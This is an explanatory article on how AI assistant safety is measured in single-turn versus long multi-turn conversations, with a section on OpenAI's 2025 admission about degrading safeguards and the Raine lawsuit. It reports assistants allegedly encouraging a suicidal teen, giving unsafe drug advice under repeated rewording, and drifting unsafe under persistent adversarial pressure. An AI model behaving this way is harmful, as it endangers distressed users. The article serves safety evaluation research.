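# Single-turn safety tests and long multi-turn conversations in the use of AI assistants

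## Reading a safety rate when conversations differ in length

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write each reply from the text of the conversation so far. Their developers and outside researchers measure how safely they behave by sending them test messages and grading the replies. The result is usually the percentage of replies that met some criterion, such as pointing a suicidal person towards a helpline. Most published percentages come from tests with one message and one reply, but some real conversations run to hundreds of messages, move from homework to grief, and gradually lead to requests that users would not have made at the start. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. A score of 99% on single messages therefore doesn't measure how the same assistant behaves two hundred messages into a conversation.

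Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write a page of notes about her cat for the person who is taking him, covering when he eats, which vet he sees, and where he likes to sleep. On its own, this request calls for a tidy page of notes. But if she wrote an hour earlier in the same conversation that she could not picture herself still being here in the spring, the notes alone are no longer an adequate reply. A careful friend would stop and ask how she is. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with this pattern, in which earlier signs of distress change the meaning of an ordinary request. A test that sends only the message about the cat cannot catch an assistant that misses the connection.

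A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. A single-turn test sends one message without earlier conversation and grades the reply. A multi-turn test grades one or more replies that come after earlier turns. The grader may be a person or another language model. Some researchers count messages instead of turns, which doubles the apparent length of a conversation. For example, in *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested models on the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from their chatbot use, with a standard stretch of up to 20 messages, or about ten turns.

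### Four ways to build a long test

Multi-turn tests have little in common beyond their length. They differ mainly in who wrote the earlier part of the conversation and whether the user can react to the tested model's replies.

| Kind of test | Who wrote the earlier user messages | Who wrote the earlier replies | Can the user react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The designers of the test, in advance | Usually the tested model | No |
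| Continued transcript | Usually a real person, in a past conversation | Usually an older or different model | No |
| Replayed traffic | Real people, in a broadly representative sample of recent use | The model in service at the time | No |
| Simulated user | A language model that plays a person | The tested model | Yes |

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) used a fixed script. In each of its 500 scenarios, a person describes a serious illness, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks which medicine to take. Two more messages seek the same information in different words, for instance by asking what clinicians normally prescribe. A language model drafted the scenarios and two physicians reviewed all of them. Eight assistants then received the same three messages in the same order, each with its own earlier replies in view. The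 script ensures that every model receives identical user messages, but those messages can't respond to what the assistant says. The user asks for the drug again even when the assistant has just named it, and never argues, thanks anyone or gives up.

Some designs partly address this problem. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) fixes the order of the user's moves but has a language model word each move to fit the conversation so far. The simulated user can refer to the assistant's last reply but cannot change course in response to it.

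In a continued-transcript test, the tester gives the model part of an existing conversation and grades its next reply. Anthropic calls this technique prefilling and described its version in December 2025. It takes real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users shared through a feedback button, and has a newer Claude model continue them from the middle. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies and sometimes handled the conversation badly. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so Anthropic presents the score as a measure of recovery, not of how likely a fresh conversation is to go well. OpenAI similarly tested GPT-5.1 on very long conversations that contain undesired behaviour from past models, which it considers close to a "worst case".

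Moore and colleagues apply the technique at every user message in a stretch of the log. The tested model writes a reply and the grader scores it. The researchers then discard the reply and return to the original log for the next message. If the model's reply to the second message would have calmed the conversation, its score at the tenth does not reflect that. The researchers also warn that replies by a different model may push the tested model into a state it would never reach in a typical conversation of its own.

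Replayed traffic uses the same mechanism, but the tester draws conversations that resemble ordinary use instead of picking difficult ones. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of the new model, the company took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite only the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. Rare kinds of conversation stay rare in such a sample, so a model's replayed rate can be close to 100% even when its continued-transcript rate is far lower. The replayed rate estimates how often the model responds safely across everyday use, while the continued-transcript rate covers only conversations chosen for their difficulty.

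Unlike a script, a simulated user can react to the assistant. One language model plays the person, reads each reply, and decides what to write next. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), the model playing the user is instructed to press towards a particular harm, while the tested model plays a companion character and is not told which harm is being tested. Because each conversation depends on the assistant's replies, an assistant that gives in at the second turn will face different requests at the fifth from one that held firm. Two models scored on the same test may therefore have answered quite different messages. *PresenceBench* (2026) uses both designs, with six three-turn scripts and six scenarios in which a simulated user responds to the assistant. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for grant applicants, Anthropic asks researchers to explain how simulated behaviour may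 differ from that of real users and to check it against real use where they can.

### Counting replies and counting conversations

A safety test with more than one reply can be scored by reply or by conversation. A reply-level rate is the share of assistant replies that meet the safety criterion, and a conversation-level rate is the share of conversations in which every reply meets it. OpenAI reports a reply-level rate for its tests with simulated users, the share of all assistant messages that do not violate its policies. In *CompanionSafe*, the grader labels each whole conversation safe or unsafe. Both kinds of result are reported as percentages, but they can be very different.

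Suppose an assistant replies safely 99% of the time and every conversation contains 50 replies. In 1,000 conversations, it writes 50,000 replies, of which 500 are unsafe. The number of conversations with an unsafe reply depends on how those 500 are spread across the conversations.

If each reply passes or fails independently of the others, the chance that a conversation gets through all 50 replies without a failure is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so roughly 605 of the 1,000 conversations contain no failure. If the 500 failures are instead spread as widely as possible, one to a conversation, then 500 conversations contain a failure and the conversation-level safety rate is 50%. If the failures are all in ten conversations that fail at every reply, the other 990 contain no failure and the rate is 99%.

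If every conversation has *n* replies and the reply-level rate is *p*, the conversation-level rate is at least 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or zero if that expression is negative, and at most *p*. If replies are independent, the rate is *p*^*n*. The figures for *p* = 99% are as follows.

| Replies per conversation | Failures spread as widely as possible | Independent failures | Failures fully clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
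| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |
| 300 | 0% | 4.9% | 99% |

The lower limit follows from what mathematicians call the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. *TRACE* (2026) contains this derivation for unsafe replies, as support for the claim that small risks accumulate over a long interaction. They can accumulate, but the bound only caps the risk from above. It holds just as well in the clustered case, where the risk for a conversation of 300 replies is the same 1% as for a conversation of one. Whether risks do add up depends on how failures fall in practice, and that takes data. (The upper limit of *p* also assumes conversations of equal length. If a few enormous conversations hold all the failures, the share of clean conversations can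 be higher still.)

In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt found unsafe guidance in 26.4% of replies to the first message, 63.0% of replies to the second and 53.1% of replies to the third. Overall, 47.5% of the 12,000 replies were unsafe, and 71.6% of the 4,000 conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. The pass rate is therefore 52.5% when counted by reply and 28.4% when counted by conversation.

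The same numbers can be used to check whether failures are independent. If the three replies in a conversation failed independently, about 87% of conversations would contain a failure (1 − 0.736 × 0.370 × 0.469), but Jamil and Schmitt observed only 71.6%. Part of the gap comes from pooling eight very different models, since 97.2% of conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro contained an unsafe reply and only 35.6% of those with Grok 4.3 did. But the gap persists within a single model. For GPT-5.4, the rate would be 88% under independence, and the observed rate is 74.2%. Failures tend to cluster in the same conversations, probably because some scenarios are harder than others and because an assistant that has named a drug once is less likely to withhold it afterwards. So 0.99^50 is a useful reference point for a 50-reply conversation, but as a forecast it would be too pessimistic for any assistant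 whose failures cluster in this way.

Clustering also changes who is harmed. If 1,000 people each receive fifty replies and 99% of the replies are safe, the 500 bad ones could go to 500 different people or all to the same ten. Those ten may well be the people a safety test is meant to protect.

### Why a long test can score lower than a short one

A long test can score lower than a short one for four reasons, and the two percentages alone do not show which ones apply.

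Exposure is the number of replies in a conversation, and so the number of chances to fail. Longer conversations are more likely to contain a failure even if the assistant behaves no worse at later turns. If an assistant fails 2% of the time at every turn and failures are independent, 2% of one-turn conversations and about 13% of seven-turn conversations will contain a failure. *CompanionSafe* generates 1,300 conversations at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns) and compares the share that the grader labels unsafe. A rise from the shortest to the longest would matter because users do face the accumulated risk, but it would not by itself show that the assistant behaves worse later on. Exposure cannot explain a low safety score when the grader scores one reply per conversation, as in Anthropic's prefilled tests and in replayed traffic, and it does not affect rates calculated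 per reply.

Degradation is a fall in the safety of a reply to a comparable request because more conversation came before it. People usually mean this when they say that safeguards wear off. Degradation lowers the reply-level safety rate itself, so one way to look for it is to plot that rate turn by turn. Exposure alone would leave the line flat. In *TAF-MED*, unsafe replies more than double between the first message and the second, and exposure can't explain the jump because each figure counts one reply per conversation. The increase doesn't continue at the third message, which draws fewer unsafe replies than the second.

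Even so, the jump may not be degradation, because the later requests were different. Jamil and Schmitt's second message always recasts the first, for example as an educational question or a question about what other patients take. The wording matters a great deal. Among conversations that began with a safe reply, 79.9% of the second messages about what other people take drew unsafe guidance, compared with 21.5% of those about obtaining the medicine from a pharmacy. Nobody tested the recast messages without the first exchange, so the assistants might have answered many of them unsafely even as opening messages. Jamil and Schmitt write that their evaluation does not identify the mechanism.

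Nearly all long tests put harder requests late in the conversation, often deliberately. Designers escalate because real users sometimes do, and because easy tests stop being informative once they are saturated, meaning that most models score near 100%. After its standard tests had become "relatively saturated", OpenAI built a newer benchmark around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well. A lower score on the replacement therefore results from how OpenAI chose the questions.

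*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of harder requests from degradation in the assistant. The study used a persistent, hostile simulated user to press each assistant to a depth of 101, and tracked the safety of both sides' messages. Past a depth of 30 to 40, about half or more of the hostile user's messages were harmless for much of the remaining conversation. The assistants' replies stayed less safe than the user's messages and declined further near the end, though they should have improved if they depended only on the latest message. The paper does not attribute the whole decline to accumulated context, which seems right, since a mild message can still ask for the next piece of something harmful that came up twenty messages earlier.

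The last of the four reasons is stricter grading. A test with only one message limits what a grader can require of the reply. Anthropic's multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm check, among other things, whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and disclosing too much. Each added criterion is reasonable, but each is another way to fail. *TAF-MED* shows how much the grading rule can change a score when the replies stay the same. Jamil and Schmitt used a middle label for replies that disclosed relevant drug information without recommending it. Counting those as failures raises the share of conversations with a failure from 71.6% to 78.7%. The choice of grader also matters. In 400 conversations assessed by both, an automated grader found a failure in 66.0% and physicians in 70.5%.

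A grader who reads the whole conversation may apply another standard. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) is about conversations that become unsafe as harmless pieces add up, even though no single exchange breaks a rule. Such a conversation passes a conversation-level test that only checks each reply separately, but fails one that looks at where the conversation ended up.

Studies of real conversations have a further difficulty because users decide when to stop. Someone who writes three hundred messages in a night may be lonelier, more distressed or more determined to get round a refusal than someone who leaves after getting a recipe, and might have received worse replies at message five as well. A difference between long and short logs may therefore reflect who the users are as well as how long they talked. The bias could also run the other way. If users who receive an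 alarming reply tend to quit, the conversations that become very long will be the ones that went more smoothly.

### What would isolate degradation

To isolate degradation, researchers can give the model the same request with and without the earlier conversation and judge both replies by the same criterion. The difficulty of the request and the grading standard then stay the same, and the model has one chance to fail in each condition. Using the same set of conversations for both conditions also removes the difference between people who stay and people who leave.

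Moore and colleagues did something close to this. They took stretches of real logs and added older messages from the same conversation in front. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the tested models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases with the ordinary stretch and in 41.1% with 350 more messages before it. This is some of the more direct evidence that length matters for safety, but it has two weaknesses. First, the baseline already contained up to 20 messages, so the comparison is between a short history and a long one. Second, stretches from early in a conversation don't have 350 earlier messages to add, so the researchers kept only the samples with enough history at each depth. Unless the baseline consists of those same samples, the comparison again mixes the effect of length with differences between users who have long conversations and those who don't.

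A deeper problem is that removing the history can change what the request means. In the cat example, a cheerful page of notes is a good reply without the earlier message and a failure with it, so an assistant could score worse with the history only because the history made the task harder. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) measured how often earlier turns matter in this way. For 180 conversations, it kept the user's last message constant and had a model answer it three times: with the whole conversation, with nothing before it, and with a summary of the earlier turns in at most 160 words. The answers with and without the conversation differed enough to change what the user might do in an estimated 44.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 33.8% to 56.1%). Most of those changes were for the better, as the grader preferred the answer with full history in 36.2% of cases and the answer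 without it in 6.0%.

Tannenbaum's percentages do not carry over to safety, because he works at a company, Aiso, took part of his sample from commercial data, and excluded conversations about self-harm and other sensitive matters, but his design does. His summary closed nearly all of the gap in quality, which suggests that a single message stating the earlier facts relevant to the request is a fairer baseline for a safety test than the last message alone. In the invented case, that message would mention both the cat and the spring. If the assistant responds to it with concern but produces a cheerful page of notes at the end of the long conversation, the length or the content of the conversation caused the failure.

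The user's words, the assistant's own earlier replies and the amount of text in the history might each do harm. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects for ordinary tasks such as mathematics, programming and summarising. Five models received the details of a task bit by bit over several messages. The same user messages were then replayed with every earlier assistant reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.027 on average. In a subset chosen in advance, the gain was 0.069 with the one-word replacement and 0.068 when the word was repeated to match the length of the original reply. Shortening the text therefore did not explain the gain, and the content of the model's own replies did some of the harm, though not much on average. The result was more one-sided in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM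 Reasoning* (2026), which made a similar comparison over 48 tasks per model. In 34 cases a model succeeded only without its earlier replies in view, and in 5 it succeeded only with them.

Both experiments graded answers for correctness, not safety. A model that sticks to its own premature solution to an equation may or may not be doing the same thing as an assistant that keeps agreeing with a frightened user after two hours of agreement. Anthropic's account of prefilling, in which the model tries to stay consistent with replies it treats as its own, would fit both. Settling the question for safety would require the same replay, with the assistant's earlier replies neutralised and the last one graded for safety.

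## How long real conversations are, and how long the tests are

How much degradation matters depends partly on how many conversations are long enough for it to happen. The companies that run the big assistants have the best data on this, but most published figures come from researchers who gathered chats from volunteers or from links that users made public. In these collections, the typical conversation is very short, but a few are extremely long.

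### What the public collections contain

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models to anyone who agreed to have their chats collected and published. Access was through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gathered a million conversations from a site where visitors could try 25 models and, in one part, compare two anonymous ones side by side. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) searched the Internet Archive for conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared by public link. By contrast, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) gives figures for a customer-service assistant in daily operation.

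| Collection | Period | Turns per conversation | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | April 2023 to May 2024 | Mean 2.5, median 1 | 3.7% go beyond 10 turns |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | Mean 2.0, median 1 | Over 90% are under 1,000 tokens |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | Mean 4.6, median 2 | Some run to hundreds of turns |
| Customer-service assistant | Published 2026 | Median 3 | 95th percentile is 10 turns |

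The token figure comes from *ThoughtTrace* (2026). A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so more than nine in ten LMSYS conversations, including the replies, would fit on a page or two.

Yan and colleagues list a later and much larger release of WildChat with a mean of only 1.61 turns, but the drop may not reflect a change in how people talk to assistants. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in that release, treats much of the activity as non-conversational, and uses only the data from before September 2024.

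Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, report means that go the other way, 6.9 for ShareChat and 3.3 for WildChat. They were studying how users respond to answers, so they counted only replies that the user followed with another message, which excludes one-turn conversations. In the first WildChat release, about 59% of conversations have one turn, and excluding them raises the mean from 2.5 to about 4.7 turns ((2.52 − 0.59) / 0.41).

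The unit of counting causes similar trouble. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023), which covers 87,957 shared ChatGPT conversations, counts each message from either side as a "turn". The 27.7% of conversations that end within two turns therefore contain one question and one answer. The 65.5% that end within ten have at most five exchanges, and the longest, at more than 700 turns, has over 350. The study then removes 8,412 conversations, nearly a tenth of the sample, as statistical outliers. Removing outliers is ordinary practice when a few extreme values would flatten a chart, but because no conversation can be shorter than two messages, the rule removes only long ones, which a study of long conversations would need.

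All of these samples leave out people who matter for safety. WildChat users clicked through two consent notices, and ShareChat users published their own conversations. Someone who spends their nights telling an assistant about a failing marriage probably does neither. Visitors to the LMSYS site often came to try out chatbots, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted some of the near-identical messages in bulk. An automated moderation tool flagged 863 of their million conversations for self-harm. Zheng and colleagues warn that the tool misses a lot, but the flagged conversations would be a poor basis for estimating how long people in distress keep talking, because there are so few and many may be tests of the model's limits.

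### What the usage studies by OpenAI and Anthropic add

OpenAI and Anthropic can see conversations that volunteers would never share. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that by July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. This is about 26 messages each, which could be 26 separate questions or one long conversation. Their classified samples exclude users who said they were under 18, users who opted out of having their messages used for training, business customers, logged-out users, deactivated or banned accounts, and deleted conversations. Some of these exclusions protect privacy, but they probably also remove some of the conversations most relevant here, since people delete conversations they regret.

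*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) used automated classifiers to analyse about 4.5 million conversations from adults' Free and Pro accounts. It classed 2.9% as affective, meaning that someone came to Claude for an emotional or psychological need such as relationship advice, counselling or company. In conversations with 50 or more messages from the user, which were examined separately, people worked through trauma, conflicts at work and questions about AI consciousness. The post describes such conversations as "not the norm" but doesn't give their share. Longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, though the person had not come for that, so an emotional conversation may not look like one at its first message.

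The sample in Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) covers 6 to 18 April 2025 and contains at most 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category. This supports Anthropic's claim that a handful of heavy users did not drive the results. It also means that the study can describe typical use but provides little information about heavy users, and the researchers state that they did not examine extreme usage.

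*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found more emotional cues in heavy users' conversations than in those of a control group. In the accompanying randomised trial, a few participants used ChatGPT far beyond the required time, and they were more likely to report lower well-being than at the start. They may have talked more because they felt worse. The study warns that effects on such a small group may not show up when researchers average or sample across the whole platform.

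### Sampling messages, conversations or people

If 90 of 100 conversations have 3 turns and the other 10 have 50, the long ones are 10% of the conversations but hold 500 of the 770 turns, or 65%. Researchers who sample conversations at random will mostly read short ones, but if they sample turns, about two in three will come from a long conversation. The mean length is 7.7 turns, yet the average turn is in a conversation of about 33.5 turns, because long conversations contribute more turns.

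Long conversations can also come from only a few people. If one person had all ten long conversations and ninety other people had one short conversation each, about 1% of the users would have produced 65% of the turns. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from the message histories of ten people, has a similar imbalance. The histories range from 115 to 12,627 turns, and two people supplied 73% of the total. An average over all items mostly describes those two, so the benchmark gives each rate both pooled over items and averaged over people.

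If a share *f*(*n*) of the conversations in any collection has *n* turns, and the mean length is *m*, those conversations contain a share *n* × *f*(*n*) / *m* of all turns. In the first WildChat release, where the mean is 2.52 turns, the 59% of conversations with one turn contain only about 23% of all turns. Each conversation has exactly one first reply, so first replies make up 1/2.52, or about 40%, of all replies, and the other 60% came after an earlier exchange. The 3.7% of conversations longer than ten turns contain at least 16% of all turns, because each has at least 11. They could contain as much as 47% if all the other multi-turn conversations had only two turns.

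Selecting conversations by what happens in them also favours long ones, because each extra turn is another chance for the event to occur. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), LMSYS conversations average 2 turns, but those in which the user comments on the assistant's answers average 5.5. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a user can't comment before the first answer. Conversations collected because they went wrong will probably also be longer than ordinary ones, since more turns give more chances for something to go wrong, even if length itself doesn't make problems more likely on any given turn.

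Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations at random, took one message from each, and weighted the results to match the total number of messages on each day. In the invented example, taking one message per conversation would draw only 10 of every 100 sampled messages from long conversations, although those conversations contain 65% of all messages. Matching daily totals does not correct this. The study puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, but their share of all messages sent is probably higher if those conversations run longer than average. The classifier labelled each message using only that message and the ten before it, about five turns, so anything the user had revealed earlier could not affect the label.

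### How common suicidal conversations are, by user and by message

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that show explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

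The second definition is broader because it includes implicit signs as well as explicit ones, and thoughts of suicide as well as plans. With the July 2025 volumes, the first estimate comes to roughly a million people a week and the second to nine million messages. Dividing the second figure by the first does not give the number of such messages each person sends, because some of the messages come from people who never wrote anything explicit and so are not among the million.

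OpenAI uses the same description of psychosis and mania for both of its estimates, 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, which work out to about four flagged messages per flagged user. Those four messages could fall in one conversation or in four, with any number of unflagged messages in between, and OpenAI rounded the estimates so heavily that the true figure could easily be two or six. OpenAI adds that detecting something this rare means accepting some false alarms, and that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. None of these figures shows how long the conversations last, so a test designer can't use them to decide whether to grade the second reply or the two-hundredth.

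### How many turns the safety tests have

The most widely used safety tests consist of single messages. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts on subjects such as suicide, fraud and illegal goods. XSTest pairs 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that an overcautious model might refuse, such as how to kill a Python process, a routine programming task. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful requests and a scoring method that checks whether a reply would really help the person asking. HarmBench lists 510 harmful behaviours, and researchers run automated attacks that reword each request until the model complies. An attack may take many attempts, but in the standard methods each attempt is a new one-message conversation. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, launched in 2024 with a much larger set of prompts, also one message per item.

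Recent multi-turn tests vary far more.

| Test | Turns per test conversation |
|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests, XSTest, StrongREJECT, HarmBench, AILuminate (first version) | 1 |
| *TAF-MED* | 3 |
| *PresenceBench*, scripted part | 3 |
| *CompanionSafe* | 1, 3, 5 or 7 |
| *DelusionEval*, standard stretch | Up to about 10 |
| *DelusionEval*, with 350 earlier messages added | Up to about 185 |
| *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* | Depth of 101 |

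Most of these tests are longer than a typical WildChat conversation but far shorter than the conversations that cause the most concern. The developers of the customer-service assistant ran into the same mismatch when they simulated its users. Their simulated conversations had a median of six user turns, twice the real median. But they stopped at a limit of eight, while one in twenty real conversations reached about ten or more.

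### Why short prompts dominate, and what they do well

Single-turn tests take much less computation than long conversations because an assistant processes the whole conversation again before each reply. If every turn has the same length, fifty single-turn tests require the model to process 50 turns of text, while one fifty-turn conversation requires 1 + 2 + … + 50, or 1,275. Developers can reduce this work by storing and reusing some of the earlier computation, but the simulated user and the grader also have to process the conversation. The conversations in *CompanionSafe* add up to 20,800 assistant replies, compared with 100 for SimpleSafetyTests.

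Single-turn tests are also easy to reproduce, because every model receives the same text and another laboratory can run the same list a year later. With a simulated user, even two runs of the same model may end up on different subjects. Tests that continue transcripts of real conversations avoid this problem, but the people who had the most relevant conversations have good reason not to publish them.

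Short exchanges are also easier to grade, though graders still often disagree about them. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations, the experts reached the same conclusion in 71% to 77% of cases. Someone grading a whole conversation has more to decide, such as whether the assistant noticed a warning sign soon enough or whether one bad reply at turn 40 outweighs the good ones before it. This gives graders more room to disagree, so a difference between two models has to be larger before anyone can be sure of it.

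A short test covers many subjects for little money and can show within hours that a new version of a model has started to answer a request the previous version refused. If it includes safe prompts like those in XSTest, it also catches a model that refuses too much, which would score well on harmful requests alone. It tests the first reply, which every conversation has and which was the only reply in most conversations in the first WildChat release. The single-turn score is the relevant one for someone who sends one desperate message and closes the window.

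Even for first replies, a perfect score on a short list of prompts doesn't show that an assistant's failure rate is very low. An assistant that fails on 3% of such prompts will still pass all 100 in a test about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). Most models now score near 100% on SimpleSafetyTests, but its 100 prompts are too few to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

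## OpenAI's 2025 statement that safeguards weaken in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote publicly that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. The parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company the same day. OpenAI has since published several sets of scores for long and difficult conversations. Newer models score higher, but the scores come from different tests, and most lack a detail needed to judge how much safer long conversations have become.

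### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began telling it about his suicidal thoughts, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. He died on 11 April 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that ChatGPT validated those thoughts over several months, gave him detailed information about lethal methods, told him how to hide the evidence of a failed attempt and offered to draft a suicide note. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which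 makes a company liable for a defective product even if it was not careless.

According to the complaint's counts from the chat logs, reported by Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own systems marked 377 messages as self-harm content. Tech Policy Press reports that 181 of those messages had confidence scores above 50% and 23 had scores above 90%. Fortune also reports the allegation that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

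These counts don't show how often the safeguards failed. The 1,275 mentions of suicide include those in good replies as well as bad ones, since a reply that urges someone to call a helpline also mentions suicide. To calculate a failure rate, we would need to know how many replies should have pointed Adam towards help and how many did.

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy "not caused by ChatGPT" and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also wrote that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT. According to Thubron, OpenAI further argued that Adam misused the product, since the terms of service prohibit asking for advice about suicide, and that the complaint quotes selectively from the logs. Jay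 Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

Both sides' counts could be correct, because an assistant can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between. To find out whether the safeguard weakened, someone would have to compare how often ChatGPT responded safely to similar messages in, say, December and March. The logs that OpenAI cites in its answer are under seal, so outsiders cannot make this comparison. The court has to decide whether a defect in the product or a lack of care caused the death, and it could reach a verdict without establishing how the safety of the replies changed over time.

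In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined the case with eleven other suits over ChatGPT so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported this and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order, dated 3 February, also paused all twelve cases until the court system had assigned a trial judge. Lawyers for seven of the other plaintiffs had asked for the coordination. The design features they blame include an "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

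Lawsuits against OpenAI were still increasing in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count four new private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the coordinated cases. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims of safety. This accusation gives a legal as well as a scientific reason to ask what a published safety percentage measured.

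### What OpenAI wrote in August 2025

The post does not name Adam Raine, though it refers to "recent heartbreaking cases". Most of it describes the protections in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. It also runs classifiers, separate programs that label text, and blocks replies they flag as breaking the rules. ChatGPT is meant to give a helpline number to users who express suicidal intent.

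OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In its example, the model refers a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it eventually gives an answer that violates the safeguards.

The word "degrade" can mislead, because a conversation doesn't change what the model learned in training, only the text it replies to. By the hundredth turn, that text includes a long record of the user's moods and requests and the assistant's answers, and the training may influence the next reply less than it did when the text was a single message.

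This is a substantial admission because OpenAI described degradation, a change in the model's behaviour over a long conversation, rather than only exposure, the greater number of chances for something to go wrong. It also said that the safeguards weaken, and gave an example involving its most serious category of risk.

The post gives no failure rate, so the safeguard might fail in one long conversation in ten or one in a hundred thousand. OpenAI also does not explain the cause or define "long", which could mean thirty messages in an evening or several thousand over a winter. The hotline example would fit an assistant that had become more likely to agree with the user as the conversation went on, but it would also fit one that missed a late request because the user had worded it more innocently than the first. OpenAI could address the first problem by training models to recover from their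 own earlier replies, whereas the second calls for a model that connects the late request with what the user said earlier.

In the same post, OpenAI also acknowledged a problem unrelated to conversation length, writing that some content got past its blocking system, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was. The Raine complaint may show an example, since fewer than half of the 377 flagged messages scored above 50%. A system that acts only above some level of confidence can miss a dangerous message at turn 2 as easily as at turn 200. Some of the apparent weakening of safeguards in long conversations could therefore come from a threshold that was too high from the start, because longer conversations contain more messages that can fall below it.

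OpenAI also wrote that it was researching how to keep the model's behaviour consistent across separate conversations, so that someone who mentions suicide in one chat and opens another the next day still gets a suitable response. This matters in a case like Adam's, which went on for months, because a safeguard that works within each conversation can still miss a pattern that runs across many of them.

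### The October test of long conversations

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on 3 October 2025 and published results on 27 October. It had built a new test of long conversations, using real-world scenarios chosen because a model was more likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in these conversations.

A chart in the post covers long conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. According to the caption, the October model is safer than its predecessor and "its safety holds up better over long conversations". This implies that the August model's safety fell further as conversations grew longer. The chart is the closest OpenAI came to supporting its August statement with a measurement. Because the subject stays the same throughout each conversation, a change of subject can't explain a falling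 score, but users might still have pressed harder late in a conversation than at the start.

The post's text omits the number of turns per conversation, the number of conversations and the August model's score. It also does not state whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations, which makes a large difference. In conversations of 50 replies with independent failures, about 99.9% of replies would have to be safe for 95% of conversations to be free of failures (0.95^(1/50) ≈ 0.999). If 95% of replies were safe, only about 8% of conversations would be free of failures (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). That share would be higher if failures were clustered in fewer conversations, up to a maximum of 95%.

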